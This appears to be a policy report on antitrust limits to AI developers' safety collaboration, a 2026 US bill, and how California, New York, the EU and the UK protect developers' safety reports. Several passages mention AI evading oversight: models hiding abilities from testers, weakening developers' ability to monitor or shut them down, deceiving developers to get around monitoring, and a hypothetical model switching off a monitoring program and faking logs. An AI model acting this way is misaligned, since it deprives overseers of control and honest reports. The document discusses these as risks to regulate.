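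Petitioning a private standards body is riskier than petitioning the government. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies claimed that plastic electrical conduit was a fire hazard and packed a private association's meeting with supporters to keep it out of the association's electrical safety code. The Court refused to treat this as protected petitioning. If developers of closed models agreed on a standard against publishing powerful models' weights, open-weight developers could cite this case, because the standard would exclude a group of competitors even if the closed developers were right about the danger.

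| Tool | Could it cover a joint delay? | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter or FTC opinion | Yes, if the agency has no objection | None |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No | Rule of reason, and lower damages after notification |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Yes, if the government approves | A defense for companies that follow the agreement |
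| Petitioning the government | No | Protects the joint request, but not a private delay |

A legal duty to wait would remove most of the antitrust problem. As Felstead notes, companies that stop work because a statute requires it aren't conspiring with each other. Executive Order 14409 creates no such duty.

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at V&E, thinks developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. That seems right for testing and exchanging technical findings, but developers would need the government's active help to jointly delay a release.

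### What have the antitrust agencies said?

The Justice Department and the FTC dealt with a similar worry in 2014, when they found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust shouldn't be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement described how federal officials would act, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress added the 2015 Act's antitrust clause 20 months later.

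For collaboration in general, companies could consult guidelines that the two agencies published in 2000. These explained how officials would analyze joint projects and described "safety zones" for those unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy and didn't reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

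The withdrawal probably mattered less to the leading developers than to smaller ones. The main safety zone covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, and none of the zones covered agreements that were illegal per se, so a joint delay by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have fallen outside them. The zones would have given more reassurance to a few start-ups that wanted to compare safety tests.

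In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into whether to issue new guidelines. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others asked them to address AI safety. According to Just Security, the agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security that summer, when the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act was before Congress. In September a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Companies want guidance before they plan a collaboration, but officials want to see a plan before they judge it.

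### The July 2026 bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House. The bill would protect cooperation on six kinds of risk, as set out in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026):

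- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity one of them controls, steals, distills, weaponizes or develops AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure and is likely to cause significant harm to security or public health.
- AI substantially weakens the ability of its developer, the government or others responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down.
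- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms.
- Someone gains unauthorized access to AI that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms or benefits one of the four countries.

This list covers much more than the 2015 Act does. Two developers could compare tests of whether their models help a novice produce a pathogen, or warn each other about a model that hides its abilities from testers.

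The bill protects companies that exchange information or assistance about these risks in good faith. It also protects agreements to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. Before starting a joint delay, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the proposed restriction. They don't need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for the delay. Officials must keep the notice secret from the public and may use it only to decide whether to seek a court order.

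If sued, companies would have to show that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill allows other purposes to make up no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action. That could be hard to prove when companies agree to delay a release. Suppose OpenAI agrees to wait two months for safety reasons, but its new model is also behind schedule. The company could lose its defense because of an email from a manager welcoming the extra time. Companies that receive information must also have internal controls to limit its use for other purposes, such as planning a competing product.

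Under the bill, companies can't exchange price or cost information, or use other information exchanges as cover for price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. It doesn't repeat these limits for joint delays, so a court would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test to catch companies that used a delay to keep prices high.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies couldn't prove their purpose. Even if they had made the agreement in good faith, he could stop it by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase overall risk. For example, he might argue that a pause by careful developers would let a less careful one take the lead.

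The protection for delays became more explicit during drafting. Latta's earlier version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, covered exchanging information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" that involved delay. The July bill expressly covers agreements to delay.

If the proposal became law, three developers could notify the Justice Department that they feared their next models could attack power grids, and then jointly give government testers 90 days with those models. They might have more trouble with a standing agreement to do this for every future model, because the notice has to describe a specific risk.

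Congress hasn't passed the bill. As of late August, FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) listed no action on the House version since its referral to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. The House version attracted five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' tracker page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Supporters also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow one. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed.

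### Does antitrust law really hold developers back?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In testimony quoted by Just Security, he said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". This distinction fits the law quite well, since a joint response to an attacker carries more antitrust risk than an exchange of technical information.

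Meserole also estimated that American models used to lead foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. If the companies' caution contributed to that, it did considerable harm. But he didn't show how much of the lead the companies could have kept by working together.

Other accounts support his description. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns in off-the-record discussions. It also quotes a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI predicted that, without a safe harbor or guidance, companies' "risk-averse" lawyers would allow little contact between ordinary employees at rival labs. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain that limit, but the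 companies could equally have wanted to protect trade secrets, which are more valuable before a release.

These witnesses aren't neutral. Meserole speaks for companies that could benefit from an exemption, and the Just Security contributors disclose that their organization, the Law Reform Institute, advised the bill's sponsors. Their evidence makes it likely that lawyers slow some cooperation, but it doesn't show how much more companies would cooperate if the lawyers stopped objecting.

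### The subscribers' lawsuit

The fear of private lawsuits became more concrete on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. He acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favorably the same day.

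Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed, largely through those public exchanges, to slow development, and that this reduces the value of a paid subscription. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that it is dangerous to leave AI safety to private deals between profit-seeking companies.

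The subscribers must first show an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that suggest one, and similar conduct by rivals isn't enough. Executives can praise the same idea on the same day without promising each other anything. But Altman also wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to begin work on consistent safety requirements. OpenAI can argue that he meant lawful work, while the subscribers can argue that he was accepting Amodei's invitation.

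The plaintiffs have also tried to keep their claim outside the legal protection for petitioning the government. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they object to an alleged private agreement, not to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. If they prove there was an agreement, they will still need to show that it harmed subscribers, which would mean estimating how good the models would have been without the slowdown.

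The filing shows that executives who discuss a slowdown in public can face a nationwide antitrust claim within a week, though it doesn't show that such a suit can succeed. It will probably make their lawyers more cautious about letting them discuss one in private. Guidance from the Justice Department couldn't have prevented the suit. The July bill might have given the companies a defense for a lawful delay, but only if they had sent the department a notice first.

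### An exemption, guidance or neither?

Supporters of a statute rely on this difference between public and private enforcement. Just Security welcomes guidance as a first step but points out that it doesn't protect companies from private plaintiffs or state-law claims. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw also needs to be able to call a rival without waiting for a lawyer to analyze the market. The article argues that the 2015 Act may not have changed much about what antitrust law allowed, but it made the law clear enough for companies to act on.

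In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow the rollout of AI need special protection. Most of those who replied opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that rules written by Congress could soon become obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. The same expert cited *Professional Engineers* and argued that antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition for safety.

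That last objection also applies to guidance. If the law doesn't let courts count safety as a benefit, the agencies can promise not to sue over a joint delay, but they can't make it legal. Guidance is therefore well suited to joint testing and exchanges of hazard findings, which are probably lawful already. A joint delay needs a statute or a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act.

The Trump administration has so far been mostly suspicious of AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that FTC chair Ferguson, giving a personal opinion on September 15, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He feared that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let established companies work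 together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported a similar reaction from the administration to what it described as a request for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request a ruse.

Ferguson's worry applies especially to open-weight developers and start-ups. The largest companies could meet privately, decide that an ability is too dangerous to release, and publicly pressure everyone else to follow. The July bill's exclusive-purpose test would help a court punish a cynical agreement, but smaller rivals might not learn of the agreement in time because the notice to the Justice Department is secret.

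Another objection is that developers cooperate so little because they are rivals, so changing the law would make little difference. Antitrust law has never stopped a company from pausing alone. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in 2023, tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead's explanation is that the companies weren't confident others would follow. One of the Chamber's experts concluded that developers don't have the right incentives and that governments should regulate them directly.

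The 2023 episode fits both explanations. A company that won't pause alone might pause under an enforceable agreement, but antitrust law is an obstacle to making one. An exemption would permit cooperation, but it wouldn't make a company give up a six-month lead or show a rival its unreleased model. Even Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit how closely the leading companies are willing to work together.

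Rivalry is a less convincing explanation for silence about distillation, because American developers share an interest in stopping foreign labs from copying their models. If they can't discuss countermeasures even there, legal advice about antitrust is probably part of the reason. Clear guidance from the antitrust agencies would be an easy way to test this. If the agencies approved a joint response to distillation and the companies still didn't share information, they could no longer reasonably blame antitrust law.

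## How do California, New York, the EU and the UK protect what they are told?

A developer that shows a model to the US federal government usually deals with other governments too. California and the European Union require reports about the most powerful models, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. The United Kingdom asks for access, which a company may refuse. Each has its own public records law, so a passage that CAISI could withhold may be open to the public elsewhere, and vice versa.

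### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Most incidents count only if they cause death, injury or a billion dollars of damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. An alarming test score alone isn't an incident. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every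 three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries can cover unreleased models, so they are the closest thing in SB 53 to pre-release consultation.

Both kinds of report are exempt from the California Public Records Act. This exemption is stronger than FOIA's Exemption 4 because it covers the whole report and doesn't require anyone to show that the contents are commercial or that disclosure would cause harm. The office must also restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know".

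The office or the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 doesn't list the internal-use summaries among the documents they may pass on, so a developer could argue that the office can't share them.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and a transparency report on each new model that summarizes their risk assessments. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

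The transparency report is due when the developer deploys the model. Giving a model to CAISI for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, but giving it to trusted partners for their own use probably does. A developer may therefore have to publish its risk summary when the partners get the model, well before the general release.

SB 53 does not stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework or misleads people about catastrophic risk, and an incident report could be good evidence of either. California's suit against OpenAI already relies heavily on what the company disclosed.

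California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In theory, a binding secrecy clause in a CAISI agreement could keep a finding from the state, but a nonbinding memorandum probably couldn't.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law. The law firm Davis Polk explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will administer the act.

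Developers will send the office the same two kinds of report as in California, but much faster. They will have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has happened. The rules on redacting published documents are the same as California's.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* clearly exempts incident reports from the state's Freedom of Information Law. The exemption for internal-use summaries seems to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to reports of assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422, so a requester could argue that they aren't exempt. The company's best answer is that the phrase describes the assessments themselves, which developers carry out under the safety framework that section 1421 requires. If a judge disagreed, the company would need the records law's ordinary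 exemption for business information. Unless the summary contained a trade secret, the company would have to show that disclosure would substantially injure its competitive position, a test much like the one the Supreme Court abolished for the federal FOIA in 2019.

New York also lets its officials share more freely. The office may send either kind of report to other government bodies, and unlike California's officials, it doesn't have to consider the risk to trade secrets first. It must also consider sending reports to the state's attorney general, who can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's legislators evidently expected the reports to help with enforcement.

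Large developers must file a separate statement naming their owners and contacts, and the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The special exemption doesn't cover these statements, so a privately held company that wants to keep its investors' names secret would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions. The office can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

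### The European Union

The European Commission both promises developers confidentiality and has the power to investigate and fine them. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations, which may be months before release. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter also report serious incidents and give the Commission's AI Office a full report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market. They publish summaries only where these help to manage the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the Act. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt a developer from the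 duties for the most powerful models.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may request only information that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Executive Order 14409 does not require deletion. The July 2026 amendments to the Act left Article 78 unchanged.

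Article 78 makes an exception where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Margoni and King (2026), writing about the Act's transparency rules, also read Article 78 as subject to these limits.

Anyone who lives in the EU can request the Commission's documents under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission may refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must refuse if disclosure would harm public security or international relations, whatever the public interest in disclosure. The regulation has no equivalent of an Exemption 3 statute, so Article 78 doesn't automatically block a request, and the courts try to give effect to both laws.

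EU courts presume that the Commission's files on mergers and cartels are confidential as a whole, and the Commission would probably ask them to treat its files on an AI investigation the same way. Without that presumption, a company may have to justify withholding each passage. In *PTC Therapeutics v. EMA* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice allowed the medicines agency to release most of a clinical study report on a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because the manufacturer hadn't shown how releasing particular passages would harm it. The US judges in *Seife* let the FDA black out parts of similar reports on a drug for the same disease.

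Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for the weights, the source code and anything else the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of its testing where they would threaten the tests' integrity or confidentiality. This keeps the developer from studying the tests, but it also removes evidence that could help trace a leak.

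Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, a developer's documents may reach a rival's advisers. Suppose Anthropic volunteers a technical report during proceedings against OpenAI. After the Commission sends OpenAI its preliminary findings, OpenAI's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, including Anthropic's report, but they can't show it to OpenAI. Under the regulation, Anthropic agreed to this by volunteering the report. The Commission can withhold a document from the advisers only in exceptional circumstances.

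If the Commission asks, Anthropic must also say which information is secret and why, or the Commission may treat it as not confidential. If officials find an overriding interest in disclosure, they give the company a week to object. They can then order disclosure on as little as one more week's notice, which leaves hardly any time to go to court.

Article 78 restricts disclosure, but it doesn't stop the Commission from using a developer's report to investigate that developer. Stanciuc reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October whether the breaches had affected organizations based in the EU.

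### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law that requires developers to submit models, so the AI Security Institute receives only what each company agrees to provide. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model before its launch in September 2026, though it gave access to similar US organizations. The government also keeps the list of models private. When a member of Parliament asked in January which companies had provided early access, the minister Kanishka Narayan declined to answer, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that the institute aims to publish results where possible.

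The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000. When the department received a request under that Act about one of the institute's events, it released part of the information (*Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference*, 2024).

Three exemptions matter most to developers:

- **Commercial interests (section 43)** covers trade secrets and anything whose release would be likely to harm a company's commercial interests. It applies whoever produced the information, so it can protect the institute's own test scores, which Exemption 4 may not do in Washington. But officials may use it only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.
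- **Information given in confidence (section 41)** covers information from an outside party who could sue over its release. There is no separate balancing test, though a court would consider the public interest when deciding whether the party could win. A written promise of confidentiality helps here. The exemption doesn't cover results that the institute produces itself, unless they reveal what the company told it.
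- **National security (section 24)** also requires a balance of public interests. A minister can certify that the exemption is necessary, and the certificate is conclusive unless someone successfully appeals. Information that comes from the intelligence agencies has its own exemption, with no balancing.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which hears complaints about refusals, has recently accepted all three exemptions. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) let the Home Office withhold an evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum applications, partly under section 41. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) upheld the department's use of section 43 for records of meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. A month earlier, the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) upheld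 the department's use of section 24 for information about the 2024 election. These decisions are encouraging for developers, but none concerned a dangerous model, where the public interest in disclosure could be much stronger.

The institute can't fine anyone. The law of confidence also limits what officials may do with information a company gave them for one purpose, but it allows exceptions. In *Woolgar v. Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2000), the Court of Appeal let the police give a nurse's confidential interview to the nursing regulator because the public interest justified it. The institute could make a similar argument for warning a British regulator about a model.

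### One report, five governments

Suppose that in February 2027 a developer discovers that its unreleased model, while doing ordinary work inside the company, switched off a monitoring program and faked the logs. The developer concludes that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, so it must report to California and New York. It sends both states a ten-page document, includes the same document in its model report for the European Commission, and voluntarily gives copies to Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI. The document describes the steps the model took, a secret training method that may have caused the behavior, and a warning that managers had ignored.

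| Recipient | Can the public get it? | Who else in government may see it? | Can officials use it in enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Exempt as a whole | The legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government | Yes |
| New York | Exempt as a whole | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion | Yes |
| European Union | Depends on the exceptions, some of which the public interest can override | National authorities, and foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements | Yes, with large fines |
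| United Kingdom | Depends on the exemptions, several of which require a balance of interests | Depends on the agreement and the law of confidence | Not by the institute, but perhaps by a regulator it informs |
| Washington | Depends on FOIA, passage by passage | Other agencies, depending on the agreement | No general bar |

Which rule is weakest depends on the passage. The training method is a trade secret under FOIA, so a requester would have a better chance of getting it in the UK or the EU, where the public interest in disclosure might outweigh the company's interest. The steps the model took are sensitive everywhere, and at the US federal level the 2015 Act would probably protect them if it is still in force. The ignored warning is most exposed at the US federal level, where it may not count as commercial information.

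A journalist can ask all five governments for the same passage and needs only one to release it. If each had an independent 5% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one would is about 23%. Once the passage is public, the California and New York exemptions have little practical value.

A promise by CAISI not to tell regulators also does little to protect a developer from enforcement if California's attorney general can get the same ten pages from another state office. The developer can reduce this risk by sending each government only what it needs or requires. California and New York, for example, don't require the training method. But what the developer sends to each government has to be consistent, because both states and the Commission can penalize misleading statements.

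### When governments share findings

A report loses its original legal protection when it moves to another government. If California sends an incident report to CAISI, the state's exemption doesn't bind the federal government, and FOIA applies to the new copy. The developer may not learn of a request for that copy, because Executive Order 12600 requires notice to the submitter, which could be the state government. New York's exemption explicitly still covers a report shared with other government bodies, but New York can't change federal or California records laws.

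California and New York may each decide to accept a federal incident report in place of a state one. In California, the developer would then send one report instead of two, but it would have whatever protection federal law offered instead of the state's blanket exemption. New York would still require a copy of the federal report.

Sharing information between countries can strengthen secrecy. Exemption 4 can cover a test score that Britain's institute gives CAISI. US officials can also classify the score more easily, because the executive order on classified information presumes that unauthorized disclosure of foreign government information damages national security. Britain can withhold confidential information it receives from another state, though officials must weigh the public interest. If either government passed a finding to the Commission, the EU's exception for international relations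 might apply, and no public interest could override it.

But the Commission would then know about the hazard and could use its own powers to demand the developer's documents. The Commission could end up investigating a company that had volunteered a finding to a British institute with no power to fine it. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, but such an agreement doesn't prevent either side from acting on the information.

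A developer can ask CAISI and the British institute to name the bodies that may receive its information, and to get its consent before sharing it with anyone else. It can't get the same promise from California or New York about incident reports, because state law lets officials share those reports.

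## Would weak protection keep developers away?

People who want stronger legal protection often argue that a developer may decide not to write a report if it can't control where the report will end up. They are claiming both that weak protection leads developers to skip pre-release consultation and that it leads those who attend to say less. A developer might, for example, let officials test the model but not mention an experiment that alarmed its own engineers. Attendance is fairly easy to observe because agencies announce agreements and count evaluations, but candor is much harder to judge because outsiders rarely learn what a company left out.

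### A simple decision rule

A developer that cares only about its own costs and benefits should consult the government if

B + R > L

B is the benefit of consulting, such as expert testing and early warning of a flaw. R is what the developer would lose by refusing, which might include officials' goodwill or a smooth launch. L is the expected loss from exposure, found by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by the damage it would do and adding the results. L should include only the extra risk that consultation creates. A hospital's lawyers could demand the developer's internal test logs even if the developer had never spoken to CAISI, so that risk doesn't count.

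The numbers below are invented, in millions of dollars, and assume weak legal protection.

| | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of consulting (B) | 12 | 10 |
| Cost of refusing (R) | 20 | 1 |
| Expected loss from leaked secrets | 18 | 3 |
| Expected loss from use of a hazard finding against the developer | 8 | 12 |
| Total expected loss (L) | 26 | 15 |
| B + R − L | +6 | −4 |

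The closed developer consults the government, while the open-weight developer stays away. A leak would hurt the open-weight developer less because it will soon publish its weights anyway. But it can't recall them afterward, so a report proving that it knew about a hazard could do it more damage in court. It also loses little by refusing to consult, since the federal framework apparently excludes open models.

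If Congress passed a law that halved both kinds of expected loss, the open-weight developer's balance would rise from −4 to +3.5, so it would consult. The closed developer would consult under either law. But if it lost nothing by refusing, its balance under the old law would be −14, and it would stay away too.

With the same numbers, a developer may attend but say less. Suppose $7 million of the closed developer's $12 million benefit comes from discussing one hazard finding with officials, and that finding accounts for all $8 million in expected losses of that kind. The developer is then $1 million better off attending and omitting the finding. Raising the cost of refusal from $20 million to $200 million wouldn't change this, because the developer avoids that cost by attending. Halving the $8 million loss would lead the developer to report the finding. So would a 10% chance that officials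 discover the omission and impose a $30 million cost, which would add $3 million to the expected cost of omitting the finding.

Real companies don't calculate this precisely, and some of their staff would report a serious danger whatever the consequences. The rule also leaves out harm to other people unless they can make the developer pay for it, so the public may want more consultation than the developer does.

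### What happened when the 2015 Act lapsed?

If legal protection drives sharing, companies should have shared less when the 2015 Act lapsed for six weeks in the fall of 2025. The largest reported drop is more than 70%, in the volume of indicators passing through formal channels. Michael Centrella of the security company SecurityScorecard gave that figure in an opinion article published during the lapse, CyberScoop's *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration*. He cited "preliminary data" from industry groups and federal partners, but didn't name them, give the counts or explain which periods he was comparing. He also reported that some industry groups were sending alerts 24 to 48 hours late.

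That figure comes from an advocate of renewal, and others can't check it. The official counts in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by Homeland Security's inspector general, end in 2024. Even if the drop was real, the lapse might not have caused it. A government shutdown began and ended on the same days as the lapse and sent home many of the federal employees who handle these reports. The second lapse, in early 2026, ran only from a Saturday to a Tuesday, too short to show much.

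People who work in threat-information sharing described a smaller effect. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) acknowledges that sharing "did not collapse", though uncertainty slowed it, even though the article argues for making the law permanent. The chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the health industry's sharing group, said some companies were less willing to give the government critical information. He also saw less information coming from federal agencies, which the shutdown could explain. A senior director at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said companies were involving lawyers more often before sharing.

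Lawyers were recommending this. Morrison Foerster told clients that they could still share information but should consult counsel, document their reasons and review their existing agreements. These steps take time, so a company with an urgent warning might still send it, but a few days late. That delay matters more in a 30-day review than in an ordinary exchange of threat data.

Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. That is plausible, since existing members already have contracts, contacts and their lawyers' approval, while a newcomer still has to persuade its lawyers. Most AI developers are new to this kind of sharing, so they may be more sensitive to legal uncertainty than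 the alliance's members.

The other evidence is prediction and expert opinion. The 35 business groups that wrote to Congress in November argued that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty" the Act provides, according to Starks, but they were lobbying for renewal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) held a multi-day meeting of experts from government, industry and universities, and its *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists insufficient data sharing among the main challenges they identified. Bureaucracy Times adds that experts considered uncertainty about liability a key reason companies are reluctant to volunteer information about AI tools. That is closer to pre-release consultation than anything in the lapse data, but it is still expert opinion.

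### Automated sharing while protection was in force

Homeland Security's Automated Indicator Sharing system, which began in 2016, provides a longer record. The 2015 Act protected its users throughout the years in the table. The counts, from the department's inspector general, include defensive measures as well as indicators.

| Year | Items shared | Participants outside the federal government | Federal participants |
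|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 155 | 33 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 219 | 33 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 223 | 45 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 252 | 52 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 129 | 21 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 117 | 18 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 71 | 17 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 87 | 18 |

Between 2020 and 2022 the volume fell by 93%, though the law stayed the same. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* covers the earlier audit that found this decline. Much of the drop came from a single federal participant, which had contributed about 9 million items and then stopped because it was worried about the system's security, not about lawsuits.

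The 2024 recovery also depended on one participant. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March and added more than 4 million items to each of two collections, one for federal agencies and one open to all participants. Without those items, the total for 2024 would have been no more than about 2.3 million. This is another reason to be cautious about Centrella's 70%, because one large contributor can cause a change of that size by leaving.

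The number of participants, which is less sensitive to a single contributor, also fell. Outside the federal government it dropped 65%, from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024. The inspector general blamed inadequate outreach by the cybersecurity agency. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), had found limited progress on the quality of the information even while participation was still growing. The agency had too few staff, and too few participants contributed their own data. The inspector general later surveyed 135 participants. The ten who replied, all private, called the system useful, but they may have been the most satisfied.

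By then, all seven responsible agencies had developed the sharing policies and procedures that the Act required, according to a 2023 GAO report. Protection in both the statute and official procedures was therefore not enough to keep companies in the system.

Companies may have moved to private channels instead of sharing less. The Internet Governance Project's *Don't Renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026) argues that they prefer industry groups and paid services, which check the data and explain which threats matter to a particular business. It concludes that Congress should let the Act expire. But the Act also protects companies when they share with each other, so it can still help those that use private channels. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's sharing group, credits the law with removing "risks (real or perceived)" that had kept many companies out of voluntary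 sharing. It also argues that success should be judged by whether the information helps someone reduce a risk, not by the number of indicators shared.

Other government channels were doing better. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that sharing had improved during 2023 and 2024. Besides the automated system, agencies used email, written reports and face-to-face conversations. These are much more like a developer's dealings with CAISI than a stream of suspicious internet addresses is. The report also found that the Commerce Department, where CAISI is based, shared threat information only when required to.

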